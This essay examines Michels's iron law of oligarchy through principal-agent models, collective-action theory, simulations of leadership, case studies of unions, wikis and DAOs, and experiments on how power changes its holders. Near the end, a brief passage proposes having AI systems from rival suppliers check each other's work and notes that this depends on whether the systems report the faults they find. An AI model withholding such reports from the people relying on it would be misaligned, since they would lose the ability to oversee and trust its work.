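Ignorant principals can still partly protect themselves. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify without effort once she sees it, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. If one of the serious projects would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her hard evidence that rules that project out. A union secretary can show the members an employer's signed offer, but he can't prove in the same way that the employer would never have offered more.

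The size of the possible loss matters too. In the worked example, the agent's favourite at worst yields nothing. Suppose instead that the principal loses L whenever it isn't also her favourite. She should then approve it unread only if αB exceeds (1 − α)L. At α = 0.5 she should refuse if the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, while at α = 0.9 she should accept a possible loss of almost nine times the gain. Rubber-stamping is thus a reasonable policy towards an agent whose mistakes are tolerable or rare, which is all that Aghion and Tirole claim for it.

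### Overload and urgency

A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. In Aghion and Tirole's model of this, the burden of her effort depends on the total, mE, where m is the number of subordinates and E is the chance that she understands any one subordinate's projects. If the subordinates' own efforts stay the same, so does her best total, and each subordinate's share of it shrinks as m grows. Suppose a committee oversees a single office and understands half its proposals, while the office understands 90 per cent of them (e = 0.9). The office decides the 45 per cent of cases that it understands and the committee does not. If the committee oversees ten such offices, it will understand only 5 per cent of each one's proposals, and each office will decide about 86 per cent. The offices would also work harder because the committee would overrule them less often, which would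 give the committee even less reason to check.

Principals may give up real authority deliberately and be better off, so this is not simply a failure of supervision. Aghion and Tirole prove that a principal in their model should always take on more subordinates than she would if more supervision did not discourage them. Being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable, and subordinates who expect to get their way take more initiative. They add that a promise to play golf instead would not work, because she could always cancel the game.

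A shortage of time has a similar effect even with one subordinate. Suppose the principal can begin her study only after the agent has made his proposal, and the opportunity will expire. The sooner it expires, the less time is worth spending on study, so she approves urgent proposals after a cursory look or none. An agent whose goals differ from hers might gain by submitting his proposal late. But lateness may make her suspicious, since an agent who shared her goals would have no reason to wait. The paper mentions this possibility but does not work it out.

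A decision can be urgent without anyone making it so. An employer's offer may lapse on Friday whether or not the secretary wants the members to hurry. If AI systems could analyse the offer and draft a reply in minutes, most of the delay would come from the members' discussion, and cutting that discussion short would look like the obvious way to save time.

### Why a majority may not act

So far the members have counted as a single principal, but there are thousands of them. Before Michels, the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca had made a separate argument that a small group has an advantage over a large one. In *Elementi di scienza politica* (1896), translated as *The Ruling Class*, he argued that a hundred people who act together will defeat a thousand who do not, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time. He also thought that a minority is easier to organise because it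 is small. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and ten thousand form nearly fifty million, so the larger group could never settle a matter by private conversation. It could use a newspaper or an assembly instead, but whoever ran it would have some of the minority's advantages.

Mosca's argument does not require the hundred to be vain, but it does require them to want the same thing. Even then, a determined minority does not always win. *Convergence to consensus in heterogeneous groups and the emergence of informal leadership* describes an earlier series of models in which members choose between two options. A strongly biased minority could control the outcome when the other members also had a bias, but adding unbiased members returned control to the numerical majority. People with no strong opinion may therefore protect a group against an organised minority, whereas Michels saw them mainly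 as its followers.

The American economist Mancur Olson explained why the thousand might stay unorganised even if organising would benefit them all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) he considered benefits, such as a wage rise for everyone in a trade, that reach all members of a group whether or not they helped to produce them. Each member bears the full burden of his own effort but receives only his share of what it achieves. In a large group he will therefore usually leave the work to others, unless someone compels him or rewards him separately for doing it. In a small group a single member's share may be large enough that he would benefit even if he did all the work himself.

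The office of a hypothetical union with 10,000 members has drafted a wage claim. There is a 10 per cent chance that the draft contains a mistake that would cost each member £50. Checking it would take one member a day, which each member values at £100, and would certainly find and correct any mistake. The expected gain to the union is £50,000, or five hundred times the cost, but the member who does the checking can expect to gain only £5. No member checks the draft, because each compares that £5 with the £100 cost. An observer might mistake this for apathy.

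Explaining members' neglect by the time checking takes leads to different predictions from explaining it by temperament. If the mistake would cost each member £2,000, the expected gain to one member is £200, and checking is worth a day of her time even if nobody else does it, though she would still prefer that somebody else did. Members who calculate in this way ignore small matters and attend to large ones, whereas members who are passive by nature would presumably neglect both. Weber's business people, who know their own field because a mistake could ruin them, fit the first pattern.

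The calculation also depends on a trait of the members, because it assumes that each cares only about her own money. In the original example, a member who valued other members' money at a five-hundredth of her own would find the day's work worthwhile, and people who join unions probably care about each other more than that. This would not solve the problem, because an office that produces sixty drafts a year would require sixty days of checking, and even a willing member would run out of time. In that case, the division of labour explains the problem without Olson's argument.

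The members could also each pay a penny towards the £100 and hire an auditor. This is cheap and often sensible, but they then have to take the auditor's report on trust too. Whether that helps depends on whether the auditor has any reason to agree with the office.

Aghion and Tirole consider several equal principals who want the same thing, and find that adding principals can make the group either less or more likely to learn about the projects. Each principal has less reason to study them, because she receives only part of the benefit and somebody else may already have done the work. If the burden of study rises steadily with effort, a larger group is therefore less likely to learn anything. The group becomes more likely to learn something as it grows if a small amount of study is no burden and any more is a very heavy one. For example, if each of the 10,000 members has one chance in a thousand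 of spotting a mistake while reading the draft on the bus, someone will almost certainly spot it.

This result assumes that the whole group is informed as soon as one member is. In a real union, the member who spotted the mistake would have to convince the others, and the office might deny it. Mosca's problem of organisation then returns. Aghion and Tirole add that if the members also want different things, the agent may be able to play them off against one another.

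### When fast agreement pays

Speed was one of Michels's "tactical necessities", and it gives a group a reason to accept leaders even if they know no more than anyone else. *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2020) models this. Each member of a group has an opinion between 0 and 1 and a level of influence. At each step one member speaks to thirty others, and each listener's opinion moves towards the speaker's by a fraction of the gap between them. That fraction is the speaker's influence minus the listener's. Influential members also speak more often. The group has reached agreement when its opinions are close enough together.

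In groups of up to a thousand, having one or a few leaders shortened the time to agreement and reduced the extra time each additional member added. The leaders had no better information than the followers. One leader worked best when leaders were much more influential than followers. Several could slow agreement because they pulled followers in different directions and were themselves hard to convince.

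Part of this advantage comes from how the model defines persuasion. In the main simulations, leaders have an influence of 0.75 and followers 0.25, so a follower who hears a leader moves half the distance to the leader's opinion. Two followers have equal influence, which would leave the listener unmoved, so the model sets a minimum shift of one hundredth of the distance. Groups without leaders are slow largely because equals in the model barely persuade each other. The model doesn't represent the quality of arguments, but in real meetings of equals a good argument can change people's minds at once, whoever makes it.

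Perret and colleagues then let influence evolve over ten thousand generations in fifty groups. Children inherit their parents' influence, with occasional changes. Larger groups produce more, but the longer a group takes to agree, the less it produces. Members whose original opinion is close to the final decision receive a larger share. The groups came to consist of a few leaders and many followers, and they grew. Followers did better than they would have in a group without leaders, even though the leaders took more. When decisions were not urgent, hierarchy did not develop. It also disappeared when influence brought very large rewards, because too many members became leaders. The same happened when each speaker could address many listeners at once, because groups then agreed quickly enough without leaders.

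The leaders in these simulations have no wish to rule, but the mechanism is less structural than it looks because it still depends on traits. Influence in the model stands for persuasiveness, stubbornness and talkativeness, and the followers' readiness to move half the distance is also a trait. *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019) comes closer to a structural account because the group appoints its leader by an agreed rule, so the role does not emerge from differences between individuals. *Playing the political game* finds that groups also develop leaders when they have to agree on their own rules. These models all use closely related accounts of how a group reaches agreement, so their similar results do not independently confirm one another.

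Aswamenakul, Marghetis and Smaldino (2026), in *Speed-Quality Tradeoffs Shape the Structure of Decision-Making Collectives*, also simulate groups that compete with one another while their members compete for influence, and examine what happens when deciding quickly is not an advantage. Science X's summary, *Do all groups drift toward rule by the few?* (2026), describes groups of 500, with some persuasive members who seldom change their minds and others who are easier to sway. Members did better when the final decision was close to their original view, and groups with higher payoffs passed on their mix of members to the next generation. When fast agreement earned more, a few leaders came to dominate many followers. When slow agreement earned more, most members came to have similar influence. The results were the same whether a group needed unanimity or only a majority.

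This is a serious objection to treating oligarchy as a law, because changing what the groups gained from speed was enough to reverse the outcome. It is weaker evidence that equal groups make better decisions. According to Science X, the simulation rewarded slowness itself, as a stand-in for problems where careful discussion helps. Equal groups agree slowly, so this reward favours them. One would still need to show that the extra time improves decisions. Perret and colleagues did not model decision quality. In their simulations, a decision affects only how the group divides what it has produced.

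Other work suggests that slower is not always better. *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* describes an experiment in which people had to agree on the largest of four sites by moving around, without speaking. The groups that chose wrongly took at least as long as those that chose correctly. The task tested perception and involved no discussion, so the result is weak evidence about wage policy. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision-Making, I* compares three ways of arranging identical managers who sometimes misjudge which of two options is better. The fastest arrangement also made the best decisions, but all three were hierarchies, so we can't infer how a flat group would have done.

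Quick agreement can also hurt the followers when the decision concerns interests rather than facts. In *Convergence to consensus in heterogeneous groups and the emergence of informal leadership*, a single stubborn, persuasive and well-connected member brings a group to agreement quickly, but the agreement lies close to what that member wanted at the start. This can happen even if the leader is honest. If the leader's original view were close to the group's average, the followers would lose little, much as Aghion and Tirole's principal loses little when α is high.

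### Competing for power as a resource

The agents in these models want a good decision, an easier job or a larger share of what the group produces. In another model, from the economist Freddie Papazyan's *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2025), they accumulate power, but only as a means. Papazyan finds that in a society with more than a certain number of players, only dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies are stable without outside intervention. A court that enforces a union's election rules might count as such an intervention.

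In this model, power is an asset that raises a player's chance of winning conflicts over resources. Players have the strongest incentive to acquire more power when they have about as much as all their competitors combined. Suppose, for simplicity, that a player's chance of winning equals his share of all power. If he has 1 unit out of 1,000, increasing his power by 10% raises his chance by about 0.01 percentage points. If he has 400 units, the same percentage increase raises it by more than two points. In a large and equal society, hardly anyone gains much by trying to get ahead, but a player who is already well ahead gains a good deal by continuing.

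Nobody in Papazyan's model enjoys power or feels superior, but everybody wants resources and will compete for them. That assumption is natural for people and firms, but for AI systems something like training reward or further deployment would have to take the place of resources. Papazyan has also become more cautious about the result. In the January 2025 slides, power "inevitably" falls into the hands of a few in large societies. The December version, *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), uses "generically" instead, which allows for exceptions.

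### Looking for real authority in practice

To find out whether any of these causes operates in an actual organisation, one has to measure who really decides. Counting how often principals overrule their agents is unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, an agent who expects to be overruled will not make the proposal. A secretary whom the members never overrule may therefore either control them or obey them. A principal may also let small matters pass to encourage initiative but step in on important ones, so that she keeps her authority although she seldom uses it. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who benefits from the decisions and whose favour other people in the organisation try to win.

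## Comparisons of human organisations

Comparisons of real organisations can show that a particular motive is insufficient or unnecessary for oligarchy, although they cannot remove human motives completely. If ordinarily ambitious people lead a union and its members keep control of it, ambition is not enough to produce oligarchy. If unpaid leaders entrench themselves, oligarchy can develop even when leaders have no livelihood to protect.

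### The printers' union

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, which organised printers in North America. Lipset, Trow and Coleman interviewed more than 400 of its members for *Union Democracy* (1956), their study of the union. Two parties competed for the union's offices and incumbents sometimes lost, whereas most American unions of the time had no competing parties.

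*Union Democracy* starts its explanation with the union's origins. Existing local unions had founded it and guarded their autonomy, so the national officers never controlled everything. Many printers also worked nights and were free when other people were not, so they spent their leisure together in printers' clubs, lodges and sports teams that the officers did not run. An opponent of the leadership could become known there without the union's newspaper. Once there were two parties, each was glad to expose the other's misconduct.

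The gap between leaders and members was also small. Printers earned good wages and worked with text all day, so they could follow and judge what their officers wrote. An officer who lost an election could go back to the print shop without losing much income or standing, unlike a dismissed official of the German party.

None of this required the printers' leaders to be less ambitious than the officials Michels knew. The two-party system depended on ambition, because challengers had to want the incumbents' jobs. The case is therefore good evidence that ambition does not produce oligarchy by itself.

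*Union Democracy* is weaker evidence about which condition protected the printers. Lipset, Trow and Coleman chose this union because it was exceptional, and its unusual features all occurred together. Printers may also have been more or less interested in politics than other workers. Night work provides some evidence against that explanation, because few people take night shifts out of interest in union politics, so the friendships formed there are more likely to have caused political interest than to have resulted from it. Lipset, Trow and Coleman largely agreed with Michels about the general tendency toward oligarchy, and they doubted that many other unions could meet the conditions they had found.

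### Rotation, lot and written mandates

The early labour movement had tried to prevent oligarchy through rules, whereas the printers avoided it largely through circumstance. When members take turns in office or are chosen by lot, nobody holds a post long enough to regard it as his own. Written mandates stop delegates from deciding anything the members have not already decided. Michels attributed the end of rotation and selection by lot to the growing need for skill, and thought mandates could work only in very small groups.

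His explanation for the end of rotation is plausible partly because, while members took turns in office, there were no long-serving officers with an interest in abolishing the system. That makes it hard to blame the change on the ambition of entrenched leaders. Elections often did not produce the same turnover. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, whose *Industrial Democracy* (1897) Michels used, found that unions with frequent elections usually kept the same general secretary for as long as he wanted the post.

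Ancient Athens is a serious counterexample to Michels's argument. It filled most offices by lot for a year at a time, including the seats on its council of 500, and Josiah Ober argues in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008) that it outperformed its more hierarchical rivals. But the Athenians elected their generals and set no limit on re-election, and they re-elected Pericles many times. They made this exception where they thought inexperience would do the most harm, roughly as Michels would have expected.

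Mandates have a different problem. If an employer changes his offer during the talks, a delegate with a signed mandate has no authority to answer until the members have read the new offer and signed again. Electronic voting would make signing almost effortless, but the members would still have to read the offer. According to Drochon, Michels similarly blamed the failure of referenda in socialist parties on the members' incompetence and lack of time. He also thought decentralisation merely replaced one large oligarchy with several smaller ones, each as powerful in its own area.

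Rotation can also shift power to people who stay in their posts. Titus Gregory describes this in *Solidarity for Their Own Good* (2010), a study of students' unions. Between a quarter and a half of the unions' members leave every year, so no student leader stays long. Elected leaders then depend on the permanent staff to tell them what the union did before and how to do it again. The staff gain this influence by staying, whether or not they seek it. A union that changed its human officers every year but kept the same AI systems in its office would depend on those systems in much the same way.

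### Unions that became militant again

Michels expected an oligarchy to be permanent, and to grow cautious because its leaders come to care most about the organisation's survival. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman tested the second prediction in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000) by comparing local unions in northern California. Some had moved from looking after existing members to recruiting new ones with disruptive tactics, while others had changed little.

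They attributed the change to three things. A political crisis in the local had brought in new leaders. Some of the new people had been activists outside the labour movement and saw the unions' decline as a reason to change. The national organisation also pressed for innovation. A bureaucratic union can therefore recover its original aims, and its leadership affects whether it does.

The study shows less of a gain for members than its title suggests, because much of the pressure came from above and the activists from outside were not rank-and-file members. A union might become more militant without its members gaining more power to direct or remove its leaders. The study fits the view that leaders' traits affect what an organisation does with its power more than they affect whether members control it.

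### Volunteers who run wikis

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Its administrators have extra powers, such as deleting pages and blocking users. They are usually volunteers, so if they entrench themselves, the reason is not a salary.

*Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested Michels's law on 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle. Shaw and Hill started from 76,473 wikis, took the one per cent with the most contributors, and dropped those with corrupted data. The median wiki in the sample had 218 contributors and seven administrators. The records included every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

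They examined how three things changed as the number of accounts that had ever contributed to a wiki grew: the chance that the wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week, how much administrators edited the pages where the community discusses its rules, and how often administrators undid the edits of experienced contributors. To leave out vandals, they counted contributors as experienced only after at least five edits that nobody had undone, and only if others had undone no more than a quarter of all their edits.

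All three measures moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. The table shows the approximate change in each measure when the number of accounts doubles, calculated from regressions that control for the wiki's age, its current activity and several other factors.

| Measure | Coefficient | Change when accounts double |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator in a week | −0.210 | 14 per cent lower |
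| Administrators' edits to pages about rules | 0.025 | 1.7 per cent more |
| Administrators' reverts of experienced contributors | 0.045 | 3.2 per cent more |

Shaw and Hill describe the last two effects as increases of 3 and 5 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth, but their coefficients imply far smaller increases. They acknowledge that for a typical wiki the differences amount to fractions of an edit per week, and that contributors might not feel this as a shift into oligarchy. The effect on appointments is more substantial. On Seattle Wiki, for example, the number of contributors rose steadily until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005.

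The measure of growth, the number of accounts that have ever contributed, is also imperfect because it doesn't fall when people leave. If two wikis of the same age are equally active this week but one has more accounts, that wiki has probably lost more of its past contributors. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore be an effect of contributors leaving.

The result for appointments is puzzling because the software sets no limit on the number of administrators and adding one requires no extra resources. A wiki could make every regular contributor an administrator. Perhaps the incumbents guard their position, or hardly anyone else wants the job.

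Evidence from Wikipedia, which Wikia took as its model, favours the second explanation, though not decisively. Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026), in *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, studied administrators across 284 language editions. Of the 21 editions with the most active administrators, 14 had fewer in 2025 than in 2018, mainly because they recruited too few new ones, although many users were eligible. In the six editions surveyed, 23,077 users met the formal requirements but had never applied, compared with 1,285 current administrators. Many potential candidates knew little about the role or had no interest in it. They also faced unclear requirements and a stressful public selection process. Incumbents may be partly responsible for these obstacles, since administrators help to write Wikipedia's policies.

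Current administrators tend to stay in the post. About three-quarters of those who answered the survey expected to be in the role two years later, and 68 per cent had never considered quitting. A small group can remain in office for years because its members like the work and few others want it. Michels similarly described members who were glad to let somebody else look after their affairs, but here the leaders can stay without the members' gratitude or veneration.

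Unpaid leaders can still be ambitious, since a wiki can offer them a career of a kind. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues explain that being an administrator qualifies a Wikipedia user for more exclusive roles, such as steward, whose holders manage user rights across all the language editions. Neither study measured whether administrators enjoyed power or sought status. The wikis therefore show that leaders can become entrenched without depending on their office for a living, but not whether this would happen without ambition.

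Rules can also become entrenched. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2015) traced fifteen years of pages that state and interpret Wikipedia's norms, and found that the pages created by the earliest users dominated the network and persisted. An early user could keep this kind of influence long after losing interest in the site, because others would keep citing a page that everyone already knew. This would not make the early user an oligarch, since later users could change the page, but it would give early decisions an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to keep power.

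Wikipedia also provides contrary evidence. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, followed the development of the site's policy on verifiability and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. Unlike counts of edits, a study of one policy can show how people argued over it, but it cannot show how typical that policy was. Open votes are also hard to interpret. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's administrator elections, argues that voting one after another in public inflates the winner's mandate, because later voters may repeat earlier judgements without checking the candidate themselves.

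Contributors to a wiki can leave more easily than members of a trade union, which limits what administrators can do to them. But easy exit does not necessarily favour democracy. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2018) examined game servers, whose players can easily move elsewhere, and found that communities seemed to benefit from a strong administrator. Players may prefer servers where someone promptly deals with troublemakers, so strictly run servers grow. If so, competition for users selects for concentrated authority whether or not any administrator wants it. However, these communities did not start as democracies, so they are weak evidence of how a democracy turns into an oligarchy.

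### Blockchain organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, can remove a different part of the traditional organisation, the officials who carry out decisions. A DAO manages a set of programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. People who hold the DAO's tokens vote on spending and on changes to the programs. In the purest version, the code carries out the result automatically, so no official can ignore a decision as Frederick the Great's officials ignored his orders.

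Voting power in DAOs is still concentrated. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Votes usually go with tokens, so whoever buys more tokens gets more votes, as with shares in a company. Much of the concentration therefore has little to do with the mechanisms Michels described. Of ten DAOs compared in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023), the least concentrated was Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote. That result follows almost directly from the voting rule, which doesn't determine who writes the proposals.

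Pahari and colleagues add that well-meant rules concentrate power further. Many DAOs require holders to register before they vote, partly to prevent tokens in the organisation's own reserves from being used to vote. In the 36 DAOs with such a rule, an average of only 21 per cent of the eligible tokens were registered. Many of the rest were held by exchanges or lending services, which often cannot register or face pressure not to.

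Another rule, used by some DAOs, gives votes only to holders who lock up their tokens for a time. It protects against people who buy tokens just before a vote, push through a harmful proposal and sell again. None of the DAOs with this rule had suffered such an attack. But in Curve, a DAO that runs a currency exchange, holders must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Most people do not want to wait that long to sell, so a firm called Convex locks the tokens for them and gives them a substitute that they can sell at any time. The holders receive the profits minus a fee, and Convex gets the votes. It now has 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve.

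The holders prefer money they can access to a vote that will rarely decide anything, and Convex wants fees. Nobody needs to revere Convex or feel grateful to it. The mechanism is close to structural, although it relies on both sides having an ordinary interest in money. It also shows how people can hand over control for convenience while the code works exactly as written.

Delegation, which lets holders assign their votes to others, had mixed effects. In a fifth of the DAOs, it raised the ten largest voters' share of the total by at least five percentage points, but in about 40 per cent of those that allowed it the difference was negligible. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that in most DAOs the delegates with most of the voting power mainly represented a single holder. Such delegation moves a large holder's votes to another address but does not combine the votes of many small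 holders. The same study found a slight trend towards decentralisation, so concentration does not always increase with time.

A count of large token holders is only a rough guide to who rules. The same person may control several blockchain addresses, and one address may hold the tokens of thousands of an exchange's customers. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote in the DAO Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) looked instead for contributors who vote alike, as a sign of inner circles. People who simply agree also vote alike, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

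### Whether it is a law

In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), the sociologist Darcy Leach objected that scholars had argued about Michels for almost a century without agreeing on what counts as oligarchy. An organisation can be bureaucratic, or adopt more conservative goals, without being an oligarchy. She reserved the word for cases where a minority holds entrenched, illegitimate power and generally gets its way even against the majority's wishes. Under this definition, an informal clique could be an oligarchy in a group without officers, but a respected executive freely chosen by the members would not be.

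Much of the evidence from wikis and DAOs falls short of this standard, because large shareholdings or a small number of administrators do not show that anybody overrode a majority. The objection is a good one, but legitimacy is hard to judge where members know only what their leaders tell them. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether members could direct or remove the leaders, although they then need to observe members trying to do so, and most of these studies did not.

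Thomas Diefenbach (2019) argues in *Why Michels' 'Iron Law of Oligarchy' Is Not an Iron Law* that oligarchy is a danger democratic organisations can prevent, and he points to egalitarian organisations such as worker cooperatives. A defender of Michels could reply that these organisations are too small, have not existed for long enough, or conceal an informal elite. The first two replies can be tested by looking at larger and older cooperatives. The third risks making the law irrefutable unless someone can identify the elite. However, the existence of some democratic organisations does not show how common they are, and it is easy to overlook those that became oligarchies or collapsed.

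Michels's original wording was more cautious than his reputation suggests. According to a comparison of the German and English texts that Drochon cites, the famous sentence originally read that whoever says organisation says a *tendency* to oligarchy. The printers' union is a counterexample to a law without exceptions, but it is consistent with a tendency that some conditions can hold back.

Drochon focuses more on competition among several elites. In the 1915 English edition, Michels wrote that better education and the growth of rival parties could restrain oligarchy. He removed the passage from the 1925 German edition, by which time he had joined the Fascists. Drochon builds on the earlier version and sees democracy as the continual challenge to whoever rules. Challengers need not be sincere democrats for this to work, since anyone who feels shut out of power has a reason to attack those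 who hold it.

Weber had made a related objection in a letter to Michels in December 1910. He wrote that his shoemaker dominated him by knowing how to make shoes, but that he also dominated the shoemaker by paying him. Party members similarly have some power over officials through their votes and dues. That power is greater when they have an alternative, as a customer does when there is another shoemaker in town. The printers had an alternative because the opposition party could take over the office the day after an election. Michels doubted that such rivalry would usually last, since he thought established leaders tend to absorb their challengers.

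Competition of this kind relies on motives that an AI apparatus might lack. A union could try to reproduce it by using AI systems from two suppliers and having each system look for faults in the other's work. Each supplier would have a commercial reason to want faults in the other's system found, but the check would depend on whether the systems reported them.

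## Experiments on how power changes its holder

On one reading of Michels's book, professional leaders become irremovable only because office makes them vain and attached to their posts. Observing actual leaders cannot show whether office changes people this way, because vain and ambitious people may be more likely to seek office. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

### Leaders who set their own pay

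Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had Swiss business students divide real money. In their first experiment, they randomly made 162 of 478 students leaders and gave each one or three anonymous followers, who had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take another 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also take another 150 while the follower lost 180. With three followers, the leader's gain and the total loss were the same, but the followers shared the loss. Bendahan and colleagues counted both extra followers and extra options as extra power.

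| Followers | Options | Estimated share of leaders who enriched themselves at their followers' expense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39 per cent |
| 1 | 4 | 59 per cent |
| 3 | 3 | 61 per cent |
| 3 | 4 | 78 per cent |

In the second experiment, 270 students first voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the option that enriched the leader at the follower's expense. The analysis covers 168 leaders, who each made fifteen decisions in three stages. Seventy-two leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and the more lucrative option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfish behaviour beforehand, 81 per cent of those with extra power behaved selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

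Bendahan and colleagues explain such behaviour with a simple model. Let x be how far the leader tilts the division in his own favour, and let each step be worth l to him. Other people accept this up to some point n. Beyond n he feels a discomfort of c(p) per step, which depends on his power p. If L is what he starts with, his utility is

U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0).

Each step beyond n brings him l − c(p), the value of the step minus the discomfort he feels at power p. If a step is worth 5 points and the discomfort is 6, he stops at n. If more power reduces the discomfort to 4, he continues past n. The assumption that power reduces discomfort is the part of the model that resembles Michels's change of character.

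The experiments did not measure discomfort, though, and incentives alone could explain the results. Suppose a leader's conscience never changes, and breaking the norm at all feels as bad to him as losing 100 points. He will refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150. Having more followers also changes the choice. In the second experiment, a leader who took 50 points left a single follower with 10 points instead of 70, but he left three followers with 50 each. Someone who dislikes leaving another person with almost nothing has less reason to hold back when there are three followers.

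The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Among leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when they got more followers, a change that was not quite statistically significant. It then rose to 39 per cent when the 150-point option appeared. Among the other leaders it stayed at about 14 per cent throughout, so longer tenure alone made no difference. This is only mild evidence against Michels, because fifteen decisions in a laboratory are a poor test of what years in party office do. To test for a change of character, researchers would also have to remove the extra power and see whether the leaders stayed selfish.

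### Testosterone and narcissism

Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the students' saliva before the second experiment. Extra power increased selfish choices more among leaders with high testosterone. The estimated effect was 1.91 for leaders one standard deviation above the average and 0.81 for those one standard deviation below it, so leaders with low testosterone also became more selfish when given extra power. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire started out less selfish, but the researchers found no sign that extra power affected them less.

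A later and much larger study makes it less likely that testosterone simply makes people selfish. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo. When the men could share up to $10 with another person, the testosterone group gave about 4 cents less on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. The study found no effect in any of its nine main tests. However, it used a single dose and did not vary how much power the men had, so it did not test the combined effect of power and testosterone that Bendahan and colleagues reported.

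Another experiment comes closer to Michels's claim about vanity. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best leadership score, but made only half of them "boss" of a group task. This controlled for the possibility that praise alone might make people feel superior. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a review, reports that high testosterone promoted the socially destructive part of narcissism in people who held power. However, a questionnaire answered just after a promotion may capture only a passing mood, whereas Michels was describing a lasting change.

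### Feeling powerful

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out the best-known general theory in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They argue that powerful people have more rewards and more freedom, so they pursue what they want, feel good, think more automatically and restrain themselves less. People with little power face more threats and punishment, so they watch others carefully, including what others want, and hold back. On this theory, a union secretary who no longer has to worry about the members' opinion would stop paying attention to it.

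*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with 269,534 participants, found that the evidence fits the theory well, though it is clearer on how power affects the pursuit of rewards than on how it affects holding back. It also found that power influenced behaviour largely through people's feelings. If that is right, an AI system without feelings would lack much of this mechanism.

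*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) separated a person's actual position from the feeling of power in 154 papers. The feeling explained behaviour better than the position did. A higher position made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but its remaining direct effect was to make them more cautious. Human officials may hold back out of fear of blame, which is also a feeling, so this result does not show that officials without feelings would be cautious.

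Acting boldly is also different from harming others. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that temporarily making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. The effect depended partly on whether other people could see the behaviour. Lamprinakos, describing work he published with four colleagues in 2024, reports that power can increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people are thinking about ethical behaviour when they receive it.

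### Findings that later studies did not confirm

Several well-known results about power have replicated poorly. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), people led to feel powerful were more likely to draw an E on their own forehead that read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that they were less inclined to adopt another person's point of view. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, records that a later project, Many Labs 3, found no such effect. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the experiment in person and online. They found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), which is compatible with no effect or a moderate one in either direction.

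Researchers had also reported that people of higher social class behave less ethically. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, surveyed 33,536 people. In a hypothetical negotiation, people of higher class were slightly less likely to use deception in the United States, France and India, with no clear difference in Switzerland. They did feel more entitled in every country except Switzerland. Class is different from office, so these results don't refute a claim about leaders. But Bendahan and colleagues cited the earlier findings on perspective-taking and high status to argue that power makes it less painful to break a norm, and their argument is weaker without those findings.

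The most famous failure to replicate concerns "power posing", or standing in an expansive posture. *The inconsistency of p-curve* (2024) recounts the original claim, from a study of 42 people, that such poses raise testosterone, lower cortisol, make people feel more powerful and lead them to take more risks. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study with 200 people, who reported feeling more powerful but showed no change in hormones or willingness to take risks. In another large study, described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants did not even feel more powerful. The 2023 review of power's corrupting effects still repeats the original claim.

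These failures may have occurred partly because the experiments did not reliably create the experience they were meant to study. The editorial *Redefining power in social psychology* (2025) says the field lacked validated measures of what people feel when they gain or lose power. Bendahan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving students actual control over money, so their basic result is more convincing than their explanation of it.

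### Body, biography and incentive

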